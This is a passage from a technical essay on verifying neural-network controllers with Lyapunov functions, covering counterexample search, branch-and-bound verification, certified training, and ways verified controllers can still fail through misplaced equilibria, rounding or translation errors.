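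The controller may stabilise the drone from the whole set, with V slightly wrong at some states. The results for the smaller systems support this, and an accurate V is harder to learn with twelve variables. Alternatively, some trajectories from the set may fail, but too few for the sample to include one. A million runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in a million.

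If some trajectories end at a wrong equilibrium or in a cycle, the decrease condition must fail at some state there, because V cannot keep falling. If that equilibrium or cycle attracts nearby states, a simulation started from a violating state close enough to it will end there too.

Simulating from states that violate the Lyapunov condition can reveal failures that random runs miss. If the states that lead to the wrong equilibrium fill one ten-millionth of the set, a million random runs have about a 90 per cent chance of missing them. A gradient search may find a violating state near that equilibrium far sooner, and one simulation from there exposes the failure. If runs from every violating state the search finds converge to the intended equilibrium, a flaw in V becomes the more likely explanation, though the search may have missed other violating states. Li and colleagues do not report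 such runs.

**Why V' is not negative.** V' is the product ∇V · f, so it is zero wherever f or ∇V is zero. If f is zero, the state is an unwanted equilibrium and no choice of V can help. If ∇V is zero but f is not, the fault is in V, which has a flat point away from the target. If V curves in the direction of motion there, V' is positive on one side of that point whatever the controller does. *PolarNet* (2026) rules out such points with an architecture that gives V only one critical point. If neither factor is zero, the motion points towards higher values of V, as in the linear example, and this test does not show which network is at fault.

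If a new V is fitted to the same controller and a verifier proves the decrease condition for it on the same set, then the controller is stable and the original V was at fault. A failed attempt is only weak evidence against the controller, since the new V may be flawed as well.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, fit certificates to controllers that reinforcement learning has already trained. They start from the value function, the training method's own estimate of future cost, and add a correction network. They also relax the decrease condition. V may rise for some steps as long as

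(1/M) Σ σᵢ(x)V(xᵢ) < V(x),

where the sum runs over the next M states x₁ to x_M, and the weights σᵢ are non-negative and average at least 1. Under this condition, even the squared distance works for the linear example. If one time step is 0.1 and all the weight is on the twenty-second state, the inequality holds from every starting state except the origin, because V is then at least 2 per cent below its initial value.

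One of the systems Long and colleagues study is a pendulum with a torque limit of a fifth of mgl, so it has to swing back and forth to reach the top. With M = 15, the relaxed condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for each of three controllers. For two cartpole controllers with M = 20, it held at all of a million sampled states. Sampling does not prove that the condition holds at every state, and the results exclude a small ball around the target because the controllers often settle only near it. Long and colleagues did not fit a certificate to a third cartpole controller, which fails from some starting states.

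In a separate experiment, they trained new controllers together with V and verified the relaxed condition formally. For a pendulum, the volume of the verified region grew from 42.87 with M = 1 to 76.68 with M = 2 and 89.59 with M = 3. The gains for a path-tracking vehicle and a drone were about 10 per cent with M = 3. Some of the extra volume may come from better controllers, since they trained a separate controller for each M. Verifying the relaxed condition also takes longer, because the region is no longer forward invariant and the verifier has to show that all M later states stay inside the box.

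Long and colleagues also discuss an example in which the stability test is too strict. The system is x⁺ = 2x + u, and the controller minimises a cost that discounts each future step by a factor γ. The closed loop is stable for every γ above 1/3, but a standard one-step test certifies it only for γ above 0.809, even though the V in that test, a positive multiple of x², falls at every step whenever the system is stable. Allowing two steps lowers the test's limit to 0.623, and larger values of M bring it closer to 1/3.

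*Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) proves that small regions where the Lyapunov condition fails can be harmless. The theorem requires V to fall at a rate of more than aV, for some constant a > 0, everywhere in the band c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ except in regions of small volume. V must not rise too fast in those regions, and the band must not contain an equilibrium. Every trajectory that starts in a set slightly smaller than V ≤ c₂ then stays within V ≤ c₂, reaches a set slightly larger than V ≤ c₁ in finite time, and remains there.

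The proof relies on V' changing only gradually between states, so if V rises at one state, it cannot fall quickly at neighbouring states. A trajectory along which V rises is therefore surrounded by a tube of states in the violating region. If there is no equilibrium in the band, the state never moves slower than some minimum speed, so the tube soon fills a small violating region and the trajectory has to leave before V can rise much.

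The theorem would be hard to use for the twelve-dimensional drone. The margin it needs at the thresholds includes a term proportional to ε^(1/n), where ε is the largest volume of a violating region and n is the number of state variables. With twelve variables, halving this term requires ε to be 4,096 times smaller. PGD finds single violating states but does not measure the volume around them, so it does not provide ε. The theorem's conditions are not necessary for convergence, since trajectories in the linear example converge even though violating wedges fill a third of every band.

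### A pass with ten thousand violating samples

Niloy and colleagues passed their controllers even though they found states that violate the Lyapunov condition. They ran a PGD search with a million samples on each of their two systems, a pendulum whose motor loses strength and a drone pushed by outside forces. About 1 per cent of the samples for each system, or roughly 10,000, violated the condition by more than a tolerance of 0.001. They count a violation rate below a small number, for example 1 per cent, as a pass. The measured rate is right at that limit, probably in part because training also stops once the rate falls below 1 per cent.

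All simulated trajectories converged, whether they started in the claimed region or in the larger region of interest. Niloy and colleagues describe the results as strong support for the claimed region.

Some of the violations may not be serious. The condition is V' ≤ −k₃|x|² for a positive constant k₃, so V may still be decreasing at a violating sample, but too slowly to satisfy the condition. Niloy and colleagues do not report how often V increases. The simulations cannot show that the violations are harmless, because they use only one outside signal per system and may never reach the conditions under which the violations occur, whereas the search covers all permitted values of the signal and its rate of change.

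For the pendulum, the controller must fail from some starting states. It receives the sine and cosine of the arm's angle φ, so its torque changes continuously with φ and is the same after a full turn. Suppose the motor's strength is constant, which the claim allows, and the arm is at rest. For the upright position to be stable, the arm must accelerate back towards it from either side. Its acceleration is therefore negative when φ is slightly above 0 and positive when φ is slightly below 2π, on the other side of upright. The acceleration must be zero at some angle between these two, and an arm that starts at rest at that angle stays there.

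This second equilibrium lies in the region of interest, so the controller cannot bring the arm upright from every state there, even though all the sampled runs converged. The claimed region covers every angle, and it also contains states that do not converge to upright, even if it excludes this equilibrium. If the region runs all the way round, it contains a closed loop of states along which the arm's angle makes a full turn. If every state on the loop converged to the target, their trajectories would shrink the loop continuously to a point, which is impossible without breaking it.

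At the second equilibrium, V' is 0, but the condition requires it to be negative. Retraining cannot remove this violation as long as the controller is continuous and the region includes that state. Random simulations miss the violation because the equilibrium is probably unstable, in which case the states that never reach the target form a curve with no area. A run that starts close to the curve still converges but takes longer.

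The practical harm is small because any disturbance would eventually push the arm off the balance point, but the claimed region is wrong and needs a gap in its range of angles. The pendulum controller of Li and colleagues avoids the problem by using an angle that does not reset after a full turn, so the torque at 2π can differ from the torque at 0. An arm that stands upright after a full turn is then not at the target, and the controller would have to turn it back.

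## When no violating state is found but no proof is obtained

Sometimes a PGD search finds no violating state, but the verifier cannot prove the condition and returns "unknown". The condition may hold everywhere, in which case the verifier's bounds were too loose or its time limit too short to prove it. Or there may be a violating state that the search missed.

When a search finds no violating state and the verifier finds no proof, the condition may hold, or it may fail at states the search missed. Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) report an example of the first case in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, where they trained a controller for a drone that observes its surroundings by lidar. The verifier α,β-CROWN had no verdict after 12 hours when it started from the whole region, but it proved the same condition in 0.8 hours when it started from small boxes saved during training. Li and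 colleagues describe the second case, in which small violations remain after the PGD search used in training has stopped finding any.

### How to tell the two cases apart

Let F = −V', which must be positive throughout the band. On any box, the true minimum of F lies between the verifier's guaranteed lower bound and the lowest value a search finds. If these are −0.06 and 0.02, the gap is 0.08 and the sign of the minimum is unknown.

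Splitting the box narrows the gap. For smooth functions, the error of a linear bound shrinks roughly with the square of the box's width, so halving every edge should cut the gap to about 0.02, and halving again to about 0.005. If the true minimum is 0.02, the bound rises from −0.06 to 0 and then to 0.015, which proves the condition on this box. If the search missed a state where the true minimum is −0.001, the bound levels off at −0.001 however small the boxes become, so a region where the bound levels off below zero is a place to search further.

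Halving every edge of a box twice gives 16 boxes with two state variables, 4,096 with six and about 17 million with twelve. Even when subdividing the whole region would take too much computation, one can subdivide a few of the worst boxes. The verifier can also minimise F directly. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, it then keeps both the guaranteed lower bound and the best value found, so the gap between them is available at any time.

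The change in the number of unproved boxes also helps indicate whether the run will finish. Each split replaces one unproved box with two new ones, so the number falls if the verifier proves more than half of the new boxes and grows if it proves fewer. If the number is falling, the run will probably finish, given more time. However, some boxes around a violating state always stay unproved, so the number may fall until only a small cluster remains and never reach zero.

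None of this helps if the true minimum is exactly 0, because the bound then approaches 0 but never becomes positive. The minimum is 0 at the target, so researchers exclude a small set around it. A similar problem can arise near the outer threshold if V barely decreases there, in which case lowering the threshold helps more than waiting longer for a proof.

### Why bounds are looser with more state variables

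In continuous time, V' is a sum of products,

(∂V/∂x₁)f₁ + … + (∂V/∂xₙ)fₙ,

with one product for each state variable. As explained earlier, the linear bounds on a product can be off by a quarter of the product of its factors' ranges. More state variables mean more products to bound. They also widen the range of each factor, because ∂V/∂x₁ and f₁ can depend on all n variables, and all of these vary within the box.

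A rough worst case shows how quickly the error grows. Suppose that each factor changes by up to 1 for every unit of change in each variable. In a box of width w, each factor then varies by up to nw, so the error of one product can reach n²w²/4 and the error of the sum n³w²/4. If V falls at a rate of 0.01, a proof needs an error below 0.01, so w must be below 0.2/n^1.5. Covering a region that is 2 wide along each axis then takes about (100n³)^(n/2) boxes:

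| State variables | Largest box width | Boxes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 800 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 41 million |
| 6 | 0.014 | 10 trillion |
| 12 | 0.0048 | 3 × 10³¹ |

Real systems are easier to verify than this. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, for example, three of the six fᵢ are simply speeds. The verifier can also use much larger boxes where V falls quickly. But the table shows why faster hardware alone does not solve the problem.

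The size of the region also matters. Yang and colleagues proved stability for a discrete-time version of this drone in 1.1 hours. Their condition does not require multiplying by the gradient of V. They also used a much smaller box. Li and colleagues look for a region of attraction in a training box with about 1.6 million times the volume.

### What a proof on a thin band establishes

Li and colleagues trained controllers for three systems with six state variables: the drone in a vertical plane, a simplified vertical take-off aircraft called PVTOL, and a ducted fan. All five training runs for each system passed a strong PGD search. They had no proof of convergence for any of the three systems, so the claim that V falls throughout the band depends on that search.

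The proof for the drone was more limited. The verifier proved the condition only on the band between c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.20001, which is 0.00001 wide in V, and took 209,504 seconds, or about 58 hours.

The proof shows that every trajectory starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 stays there forever. This is a safety guarantee, since the drone's position, tilt and speed can never exceed their largest values in the set.

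Proving that V decreases on a thin band around a set does not show that the drone converges to a hover, because V need not decrease inside the set. For example, in the system x' = x − x³ with V = x², V is 1.44 and V' is about −1.27 at x = 1.2, so a verifier could easily prove that V decreases on the band where V is between 1.44 and 1.44001. Every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 1.2 stays in that range, but all of them except the one at 0 go to 1 or −1, and the target 0 is unstable.

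The proof also establishes almost nothing about trajectories that start outside the set. In one example for this drone, Li and colleagues give thresholds of 0.096 and 0.89. For a trajectory that starts at V = 0.5, only PGD search and simulation support the claims that V falls to 0.2 and then to 0.096. Proofs on several thin bands, say at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, would show that a trajectory never climbs back through any of these levels, but it could still come to rest between two of them.

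The thin band took 58 hours because the verifier has to check every box that touches it, however thin it is, and with many variables a large share of the boxes lie near the surface of a set. If a cube is cut into 100 pieces along each axis, the outermost layer contains 4 per cent of the pieces in two dimensions but 11 per cent in six. Proving the condition only at the surface of the six-dimensional grid would therefore reduce the number of boxes by a factor of about 9, which is little compared with the growth in the table above.

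### Searching inside small boxes

Li and colleagues' adaptive verifier looks for a proof and for missed violations in the same run. In each round of branch and bound, it searches the box with the worst bound for a violating state.

A search inside a small box can find states that a search of the whole region misses. Suppose a violation's basin spans 1 per cent of the region along each of six axes. A random start in the region has a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling in the basin. If the region is halved five times along each axis, the basin spans 32 per cent of each side of the small box that contains it, and a random start in that box falls in the basin about once in 930 attempts. The small box also stops the search from drifting to a different local maximum outside it.

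There are about a billion such small boxes, so searching all of them would gain nothing. The bounds make the search useful by ruling out most boxes, leaving only those where V' might be positive.

As described earlier, the verifier excludes a violating state by moving the nearer threshold past it. The two kinds of move weaken the certificate differently:

- Lowering c₂ shrinks the outer set, so the certificate covers fewer starting states.
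- Raising c₁ leaves the outer set unchanged but enlarges the inner set, so the certificate guarantees a less precise arrival at the target.

Lowering c₂ to exclude one violating state also removes every other state where V lies between the new and old values of c₂. Most of these states may be harmless, but lowering c₂ shrinks the sublevel set in every direction. If V is the squared distance from the target, lowering c₂ from 0.99 to 0.96 removes 3 per cent of the set's volume in two dimensions and 9 per cent in six.

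When violations lie in the middle of the band, the result depends on the order in which the search finds them. Suppose that c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.99, with violating states at V = 0.4 and V = 0.6. If the search finds the state at 0.4 first, c₁ rises to 0.4 and then to 0.6. The final band runs from 0.6 to 0.99, so the certificate covers many starting states but guarantees only that trajectories reach V ≤ 0.6. If the search finds the state at 0.6 first, c₂ falls to 0.6 and then to 0.4. The certificate then covers fewer starting states but guarantees that their trajectories reach V ≤ 0.01.

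The verifier returns "falsified" when the thresholds meet, and this result can depend on the order in the same way. If violations also exist at every level above 0.6, the run that raised c₁ ends without a certificate, even though the band from 0.01 to 0.4 is valid. A second run restricted to lower values of V would find that band.

This hardly matters in the published examples, because the remaining violations lie near the thresholds. For the seven settings with complete proofs, the final values were between 0.0068 and 0.022 for c₁ and between 0.95 and 0.99 for c₂.

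### Why counterexample-guided training leaves networks hard to verify

Counterexample-guided training corrects the networks only at individual states. Once none of the collected states violates the condition, the violation loss is zero and no longer changes the weights, whether or not a verifier could prove the condition.

Two networks with identical outputs can be very different to verify. Suppose that one network outputs the constant 0.1 on [−1, 1], and another computes

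0.1 + 10 ReLU(x) − 10 ReLU(x),

using two separate neurons. Its output is also 0.1 everywhere, so no search can tell the networks apart. But bound propagation replaces the added ReLU by its lower line and the subtracted one by its upper line. The best lower bound for the second network is therefore 0.1 − 5 = −4.9, which does not prove that the output is positive. Splitting at 0 solves the problem here. A larger network has many neurons that bend at different places, and the verifier may need a very large number of splits.

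Counterexample-guided training also does nothing to make V fall faster than the condition requires, and proving the condition with a narrow margin requires small boxes. If the error shrinks with the square of the box width, halving the margin requires boxes about 0.7 times as wide, which means about eight times as many boxes for a system with six state variables.

Yang and colleagues address this indirectly. They add the sum of the absolute values of all weights to the loss, which tends to make the networks' outputs change more slowly. They also keep the networks small. Their drone controller has two hidden layers of eight neurons, and its Lyapunov function is a quadratic. The proofs for their drones still took hours.

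Another weakness of these methods is that they need a good starting point, often a classical linear controller that already works near the target. When Li and colleagues ran the counterexample stage without their first training stage, violations accumulated faster than training could remove them.

### Certified training

Certified training minimises the verifier's guaranteed bound on the violation. Shi and colleagues apply this in their method, CT-BaB, to the discrete-time condition of Yang and colleagues. They measure the violation at a state x by g(x), the search objective given earlier for that condition, with c₀ = 1 and without the outer cut-off at zero. The value of g(x) is positive only at violating states.

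CT-BaB divides the region into smaller boxes, which serve as its training examples. For each box b, bound propagation gives a number ḡ(b) that g cannot exceed anywhere in b. If ḡ(b) ≤ 0, the condition holds throughout b. The loss is

L = mean over b of max(0, ḡ(b) + ε) + λ · max over b of max(0, g(x_b) + ε) + L_size.

Here x_b is the worst state that a short PGD search finds in b, ε is a small margin, and λ is the weight of the search term. Shi and colleagues set both ε and λ to 0.0001.

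Bound propagation consists of ordinary arithmetic, so the bound term ḡ(b) has a gradient with respect to the weights. In the ReLU example, training on the bound would shrink the two weights of 10, because this tightens the bound without changing the output.

Removing actual violations is easier than making their absence provable. Shi and colleagues therefore include the search term so that training quickly reaches networks with few violations, which the bound term then makes easier to verify.

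A network could satisfy the condition trivially by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, since V has to fall only where it is below ρ. The size term, L_size, prevents this by penalising high values of V at randomly drawn states when too few of them lie in the sublevel set. The required share is the only setting that Shi and colleagues tune for each system. It ranges from 60 to 90 per cent for the pendulum and path tracking, and is 10 per cent for the drones.

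Training starts from a uniform grid of boxes and random weights, with no linear controller to copy. After the first 100 steps, CT-BaB begins to split every box in the current batch for which ḡ(b) > 0. It tries each axis j and halves the box along the one that minimises

L(left half) + L(right half),

where L of a half is what that half would contribute to the loss. The two halves then replace the original box in the training set. Unlike the verifier's own splitting rules, this one computes the effect of each possible cut, which takes more work per split but avoids cuts that do not tighten the bound.

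Training can end before every box has a bound below zero. A full run of α,β-CROWN then follows and can split the remaining boxes further. The guarantee comes from this final run, not from the training loss.

### What certified training achieved

The networks of Shi and colleagues have the same architecture as those of Yang and colleagues, so the comparison mostly reflects the training method. The table gives the time for the proof alone and for training and proof together.

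| System | Proof, Yang and colleagues | Proof, Shi and colleagues | Total, Yang and colleagues | Total, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 33 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, only angle observed | 94 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Path tracking | 39 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.24 h | 1.51 h |
| Drone with lidar | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 9.02 h | 2.8 h |

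Verification became about 80 times faster for the drone with full state information and about 11 times faster for the drone with lidar. The certified regions also grew, by factors of 16 and 164 respectively. Larger regions are normally harder to verify, so the speedup did not come from certifying smaller ones.

However, some of the computation moved from the proof into the training. For the drone with full state information, training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, and the total time went up. The proof times of 49 seconds and 0.8 hours also depend on boxes saved from training. Reusing the boxes does not weaken the proofs if the boxes cover the whole region and the verifier bounds each one again, but it means the networks alone account for only part of the speedup. Without the saved boxes, the first proof takes 144 seconds, still about 27 times faster than before. The second proof attempt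 timed out after 12 hours without them, longer than Yang and colleagues needed for their much smaller region.

The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues gives only a fivefold speedup for the drone. This figure matches an earlier version of the paper by Shi and colleagues, in which the proof took 11.5 minutes.

That earlier version also tested whether the splitting rule matters, using the drone with full state information:

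| Splitting during training | Boxes at the end | Boxes proved | Proved among boxes possibly in the sublevel set | Volume of the sublevel set | Full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis with the lowest loss | 34 million | 88.18% | 86.95% | 54.39 | yes |
| Longest edge | 20 million | 90.05% | 55.62% | 0.0095 | no |
| None, but a finer grid from the start | 65 million | 99.95% | 38.29% | 0.08 | no |

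The fixed grid had almost twice as many boxes as the full method and still failed, so the placement of the boxes matters more than their number. Both simplified versions shrank the sublevel set to almost nothing. When Shi and colleagues increased the weight of the size term to prevent this, training did not converge, and PGD search found many violating states.

The fixed grid also shows that the share of boxes proved can be misleading when a verifier returns "unknown". The verifier proved 99.95 per cent of the grid's boxes, but nearly all of these lie outside the sublevel set, where V does not have to fall. Among the boxes where the condition might apply, it proved fewer than four in ten. The share proved among those boxes alone is a useful measure of progress on an unfinished proof.

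Certified training does not always succeed. Li and colleagues ran it with five random seeds per system. Across six settings with two state variables, 21 of 30 runs succeeded, compared with 25 of 30 for the method of Yang and colleagues. For the cartpole, only one of the five runs succeeded. Certified training also did not always produce larger regions. On path tracking, its regions were on average smaller than those of Yang and colleagues. For the drone with full state information, they were about 19 times larger, close to the factor of 16 above.

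In the same comparison, the regions that Li and colleagues found for this drone with their own method had an average volume of 6.6 million, compared with 44.5 for certified training. But the only evidence of convergence in the larger regions is a PGD search, so a user currently has to choose between a small region where convergence is proved and a much larger one where it isn't.

Certified training on the continuous-time condition might narrow this gap, but only if the bounds on the products in V' are tight enough to give a useful training signal. Shi and colleagues also expect splitting boxes of states to become inefficient with many more variables, and suggest splitting on the inputs of neurons instead. The 2026 paper *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, described earlier, has already trained on guaranteed bounds for a drone with ten state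 variables, though to prove contraction rather than a decrease in V.

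## When a verified controller still fails

A verifier proves that a formula holds over a set of states. This proves that a machine is stable only if the formula implies stability, trajectories cannot leave the set, and the machine computes and moves as modeled. Any of these conditions can fail even when the verifier's proof is correct.

### A target that is not an equilibrium

Lyapunov's theorem assumes that the closed loop stays put at the target. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, state this assumption, then train controllers for several systems and use dReal to check V. One system is a vehicle that has to follow a circle of radius 1. Its state consists of the distance d from the circle and the heading error θ. The *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* gives the equations as

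d' = v sin θ, θ' = v tan(u)/L − v cos θ/(1 − d'),

where v is the speed, L the wheelbase and u the steering angle. The learned controller is u = −0.8471d − 1.6414θ. On the circle, with both errors at 0, it outputs 0, so the wheels point straight ahead and the vehicle drives off the circle. In the equations, θ' is −v instead of 0. To stay on the circle the controller would have to output the angle at which tan u = L.

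Li and colleagues trace the error to the released code, which uses a controller without a constant term. That is correct for the upright pendulum, which needs no torque at the target, but wrong for the vehicle. They also cite an open issue on the project's GitHub page that reports the same mistake. The appendix has a similar problem with a hovering ducted fan. Neither of the fan's two learned control functions has a constant term, so the printed equations give a downward acceleration of 0.28 at the target, which is the full value of g in that model. This may only be a misprint, for instance if the second input measures thrust relative to hovering.

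Wang and Fazlyab (2024), in *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control*, also assume that the target is an equilibrium. Their training loss pushes the Lyapunov function towards 0 there, but no term pushes the controller towards the input that would hold the system at the target. Li and colleagues tested the released networks and found that none of them produced that input. For the double integrator, a mass pushed along a line, the controller outputs 0.3733 instead of 0. The largest force allowed is 1, so a mass at rest on the target accelerates away at more than a third of the maximum. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the output is −0.0633 instead of 0.

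Both groups exclude a small ball around the target from the check to avoid numerical problems. Chang and colleagues require the conditions only where the sum of squares of the state variables is at least ε. For the vehicle, they use ε = 0.25 in training and 0.01 in the final check, so the excluded discs have radius 0.5 and 0.1. They describe disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, warn that excluding such a region can let the verifier accept fake results and a controller that does not stabilise the system.

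However, V' is 0 at every equilibrium, so the ball can hide a misplaced equilibrium only if the equilibrium lies inside it. The vehicle's closed loop comes to rest at θ = 0 and d = −arctan(L)/0.8471, which is inside the ball of radius 0.1 only if L is below about 0.085. If L is between 0.085 and 0.8, the equilibrium lies outside the ball but inside the region of radius 0.8 where V is supposed to be valid, so the decrease condition fails at that point. The condition also fails for a longer vehicle. With L = v = 1, the printed networks give V' ≈ +0.3 at d = 0, θ = −0.2, which is twice the ball's radius from the origin. The appendix does not give L or v, but unless the vehicle is very short, the solver probably checked different equations from the printed ones.

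### What the proof still guarantees

The system x' = −x + 0.1 has its equilibrium at 0.1, although the target is 0. With V = x², the time derivative of V is −2x² + 0.2x, which is negative for x < 0 and for x > 0.1. A check that excludes all states with |x| < 0.2 succeeds and proves that every trajectory enters |x| ≤ 0.2 and stays there, but the state still settles at 0.1. A check that excludes only |x| < 0.05 fails, because V rises between 0.05 and 0.1. Shrinking the excluded region is therefore a simple test for a misplaced equilibrium.

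In this example the excluded ball is also a sublevel set of the function V. Because Li and colleagues always exclude a sublevel set, the final error could not exceed the size of that set even if the equilibrium were misplaced.

Trajectories can leave an excluded ball that is not a sublevel set of V. To bound how far they can go, let c be the largest value of V on the ball. V falls everywhere outside the set V ≤ c, so this set is forward invariant, provided that it lies inside the verified region. The set may be much larger than the ball. For V = x₁² + 100x₂² and a ball of radius 0.1, c is 1, and the set V ≤ 1 extends to x₁ = 1, ten times as far as the ball. If the set V ≤ c extends beyond the verified region, the proof no longer shows that trajectories stay in the region.

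The fastest way to catch a misplaced equilibrium is to evaluate f(x, u(x)) once, at the target. A trajectory check also catches it if the runs are long enough and the tolerance is smaller than the distance between the target and the true equilibrium. In the example above, the check catches the error with a tolerance of 0.05 but misses it with 0.2. A PGD search that excludes the same ball as the verifier finds no violation, because the proof is correct outside the ball. If the search includes the ball, it finds that V rises between 0 and 0.1, but at a rate of at most 0.005, which a tester might dismiss as a numerical artefact.

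Conditions that hold "by construction" need the same care, because nobody checks them afterwards. Lu and colleagues use

V(s) = ‖φ(s) − φ(s*)‖² + k log(1 + (Σ(sᵢ − sᵢ*))²),

where φ is a network, s* the target and k a positive constant. They write that the second term guarantees that V is zero only at the target. But the sum inside it is zero whenever the errors cancel, for example at errors of 1 and −1. V is then positive only if φ happens to differ from its value at the target. Squaring each error before adding them up would repair the formula. A search that minimises V away from the target could find such a state, whereas a search for states where V rises might not.

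Some unmet assumptions are harmless. The theorem that Chang and colleagues use requires V to be 0 at the target, but their printed networks give about 0.21 for the pendulum and 0.27 for the vehicle. The solver never checks this condition. The weaker guarantee doesn't depend on it, because if V decreases everywhere in a bounded invariant set except inside the ball, every trajectory that starts there enters the ball, whatever the value of V at the target.

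### A set that trajectories can leave

In discrete time, a trajectory can leave a set by jumping over its boundary, whereas in continuous time it has to pass through the boundary. Earlier methods prove that V falls throughout a box B and then claim the largest sublevel set inside B as a region of attraction. Yang and colleagues point out that this set need not be forward invariant, because a trajectory can jump out of it.

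Let B be the interval from −1 to 1, and take V = x²/(1 + x⁴), which rises from 0 at the origin to 0.5 at the ends of B and falls again beyond them. Suppose the closed loop is

x⁺ = x/2 if |x| ≤ 0.5, and x⁺ = 5x otherwise.

The Lyapunov function V decreases in one step from every state in the box B except 0. From 0.6, for example, the state jumps to 3 while V drops from 0.32 to 0.11. The largest sublevel set inside B contains every state with |x| < 1, so the earlier methods would include all of these states in the region of attraction. But from half of them, the system leaves the box in one step and then keeps moving further away.

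The closed loop in this example jumps at |x| = 0.5, as it might if the controller switched between two modes. The problem is much rarer without such a jump. Suppose that f, u and V are continuous, and consider the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the target. One time step maps this piece to another connected set, which also contains the target and on which V is still below the threshold. The new set cannot reach outside the box B, because it would have to cross the wall, where V is at or above the threshold. The piece is therefore forward invariant. For a continuous closed loop, the criticism applies only to separate regions of low V elsewhere in the box. The pendulum, vehicle and drones in these experiments all have continuous equations and controllers. Yang and colleagues also direct the criticism at Chang and colleagues, but it does not apply to Chang and colleagues' systems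 because they run in continuous time.

Requiring the next state to lie in B is still useful. It covers islands and switching controllers, and it is necessary for the larger sets of Yang and colleagues, which touch the boundary of B.

PGD search misses a non-invariant set if it tests only whether V falls, because V falls even on runs that leave the set. The search objective also needs the overshoot term that Yang and colleagues include. Simulation would have revealed the failure in the example immediately, since half of all random runs leave the set.

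Chang and colleagues report simulations that showed a claimed region was wrong. They compared their pendulum controller with one from sum-of-squares optimisation, an older method that searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions. The older method's V passed dReal's complete check, and its claimed region was an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2, but many simulated trajectories that started in the ellipse left it. By Lyapunov's theorem, this is impossible if the proof and the simulations concern the same closed loop and the ellipse is a sublevel set of V within the checked region. Chang and colleagues do not say which condition failed. The simulations may have used a different controller from the proof, or the ellipse may have been larger than the set the proof supports.

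### Rounding in the deployed controller

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the device that runs it uses rounded numbers. Engineers often round further, to 8 bits or fewer, to save memory and energy.

With the controller u = −0.3x, the unstable system x⁺ = 1.1x + u becomes x⁺ = 0.8x. V = |x| then falls by a fifth at every step, which proves stability. But if the device rounds u to the nearest multiple of 0.1, the controller outputs 0 whenever |x| is below about 0.167, and the state grows by 10 per cent per step. Starting from 0.1, the state climbs to 0.177, where the controller outputs −0.1 and pushes it back to 0.095. It then climbs again and never converges.

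The original proof still has some value, because it leaves a margin. The rounding error in u is at most 0.05, so

|x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x| + 0.05,

and the state ends up within 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 of the target. An 8-bit controller with 256 levels between −1 and 1 has an error of at most 0.004, which reduces this distance to about 0.02. The same calculation works for any verified V if one knows how fast it falls and how much the rounding can change the next state.

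Simulating the deployed code reveals the cycle if the tolerance is below about 0.08, but simulating the original network does not, no matter how many runs are used. PGD search works poorly on the rounded controller because the controller's output is constant between jumps and so has no useful gradient. One can instead search with the original network, then recompute V at the worst states with the deployed one.

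### Rounding in the verifier

The verifier's bounds are also subject to rounding error. Near 100, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ apart. If a calculation has intermediate values near 100 and produces a lower bound of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the true bound may be negative. A verifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, though this makes it somewhat slower.

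In 2020, Jia and Rinard showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate real proofs. They found images that a classifier mislabels even though an exact verifier had reported that none existed within the permitted range. Rounding every bound outwards prevents these errors, but the resulting bounds only cover the output that exact arithmetic would give. The deployed network's output can differ from this because the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. In 2025, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and behave differently on the device than in the verifier.

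These networks were deliberately designed to amplify rounding errors, and an ordinary controller is unlikely to amplify them so strongly. In a Lyapunov check, rounding matters mostly where V barely decreases, which happens near the target and wherever training has left a narrow margin. A PGD search run at the same precision cannot settle these cases. Requiring V to decrease by a margin well above the rounding error can settle them, but it means excluding a larger set around the target from the check.

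Some proofs loosen the condition instead. Chang and colleagues report that they "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" for the ducted fan and for a robot made of linked arms, so that dReal would not run into numerical problems. The effect depends on the form of the condition. The tolerance in the tutorial by Li and colleagues does little harm, because V also has to shrink by a tenth at each step. If the condition is only V' < 0, relaxing it to V' < η means it no longer implies convergence. A system that never moves would satisfy it, because V' is 0 everywhere.

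### Bugs and mistakes in translation

A verifier is a large program, and a bug can make it wrongly report "verified". The VNN-COMP contest exposes some of these bugs by testing verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples.

A verifier that passes these tests may still have a bug in an operation they do not use. The contest's networks are classifiers, whereas a Lyapunov condition also contains sines, products and, in continuous time, the gradient of V. For example, Li and colleagues use linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid. These derivatives are bell-shaped, and the right bound depends on where the interval lies relative to the curve's inflection points. A mistake in one of these cases would affect every proof that uses that case. An easy way to look for such a mistake is to draw random intervals, compute the bounds, and check at many points that the function lies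 between them.

Errors can also occur before the verifier runs. Lu and colleagues point out that a user of a solver such as dReal has to extract the network's weights and write out the network, its derivative, the equations of motion and the controller in basic operations. If the user makes a mistake, the proof applies to a different system. Comparing the written-out formula with the original program at a few thousand random states would reveal most such mistakes. It would probably also have revealed whether Chang and colleagues gave the solver the same vehicle that they describe in their appendix.

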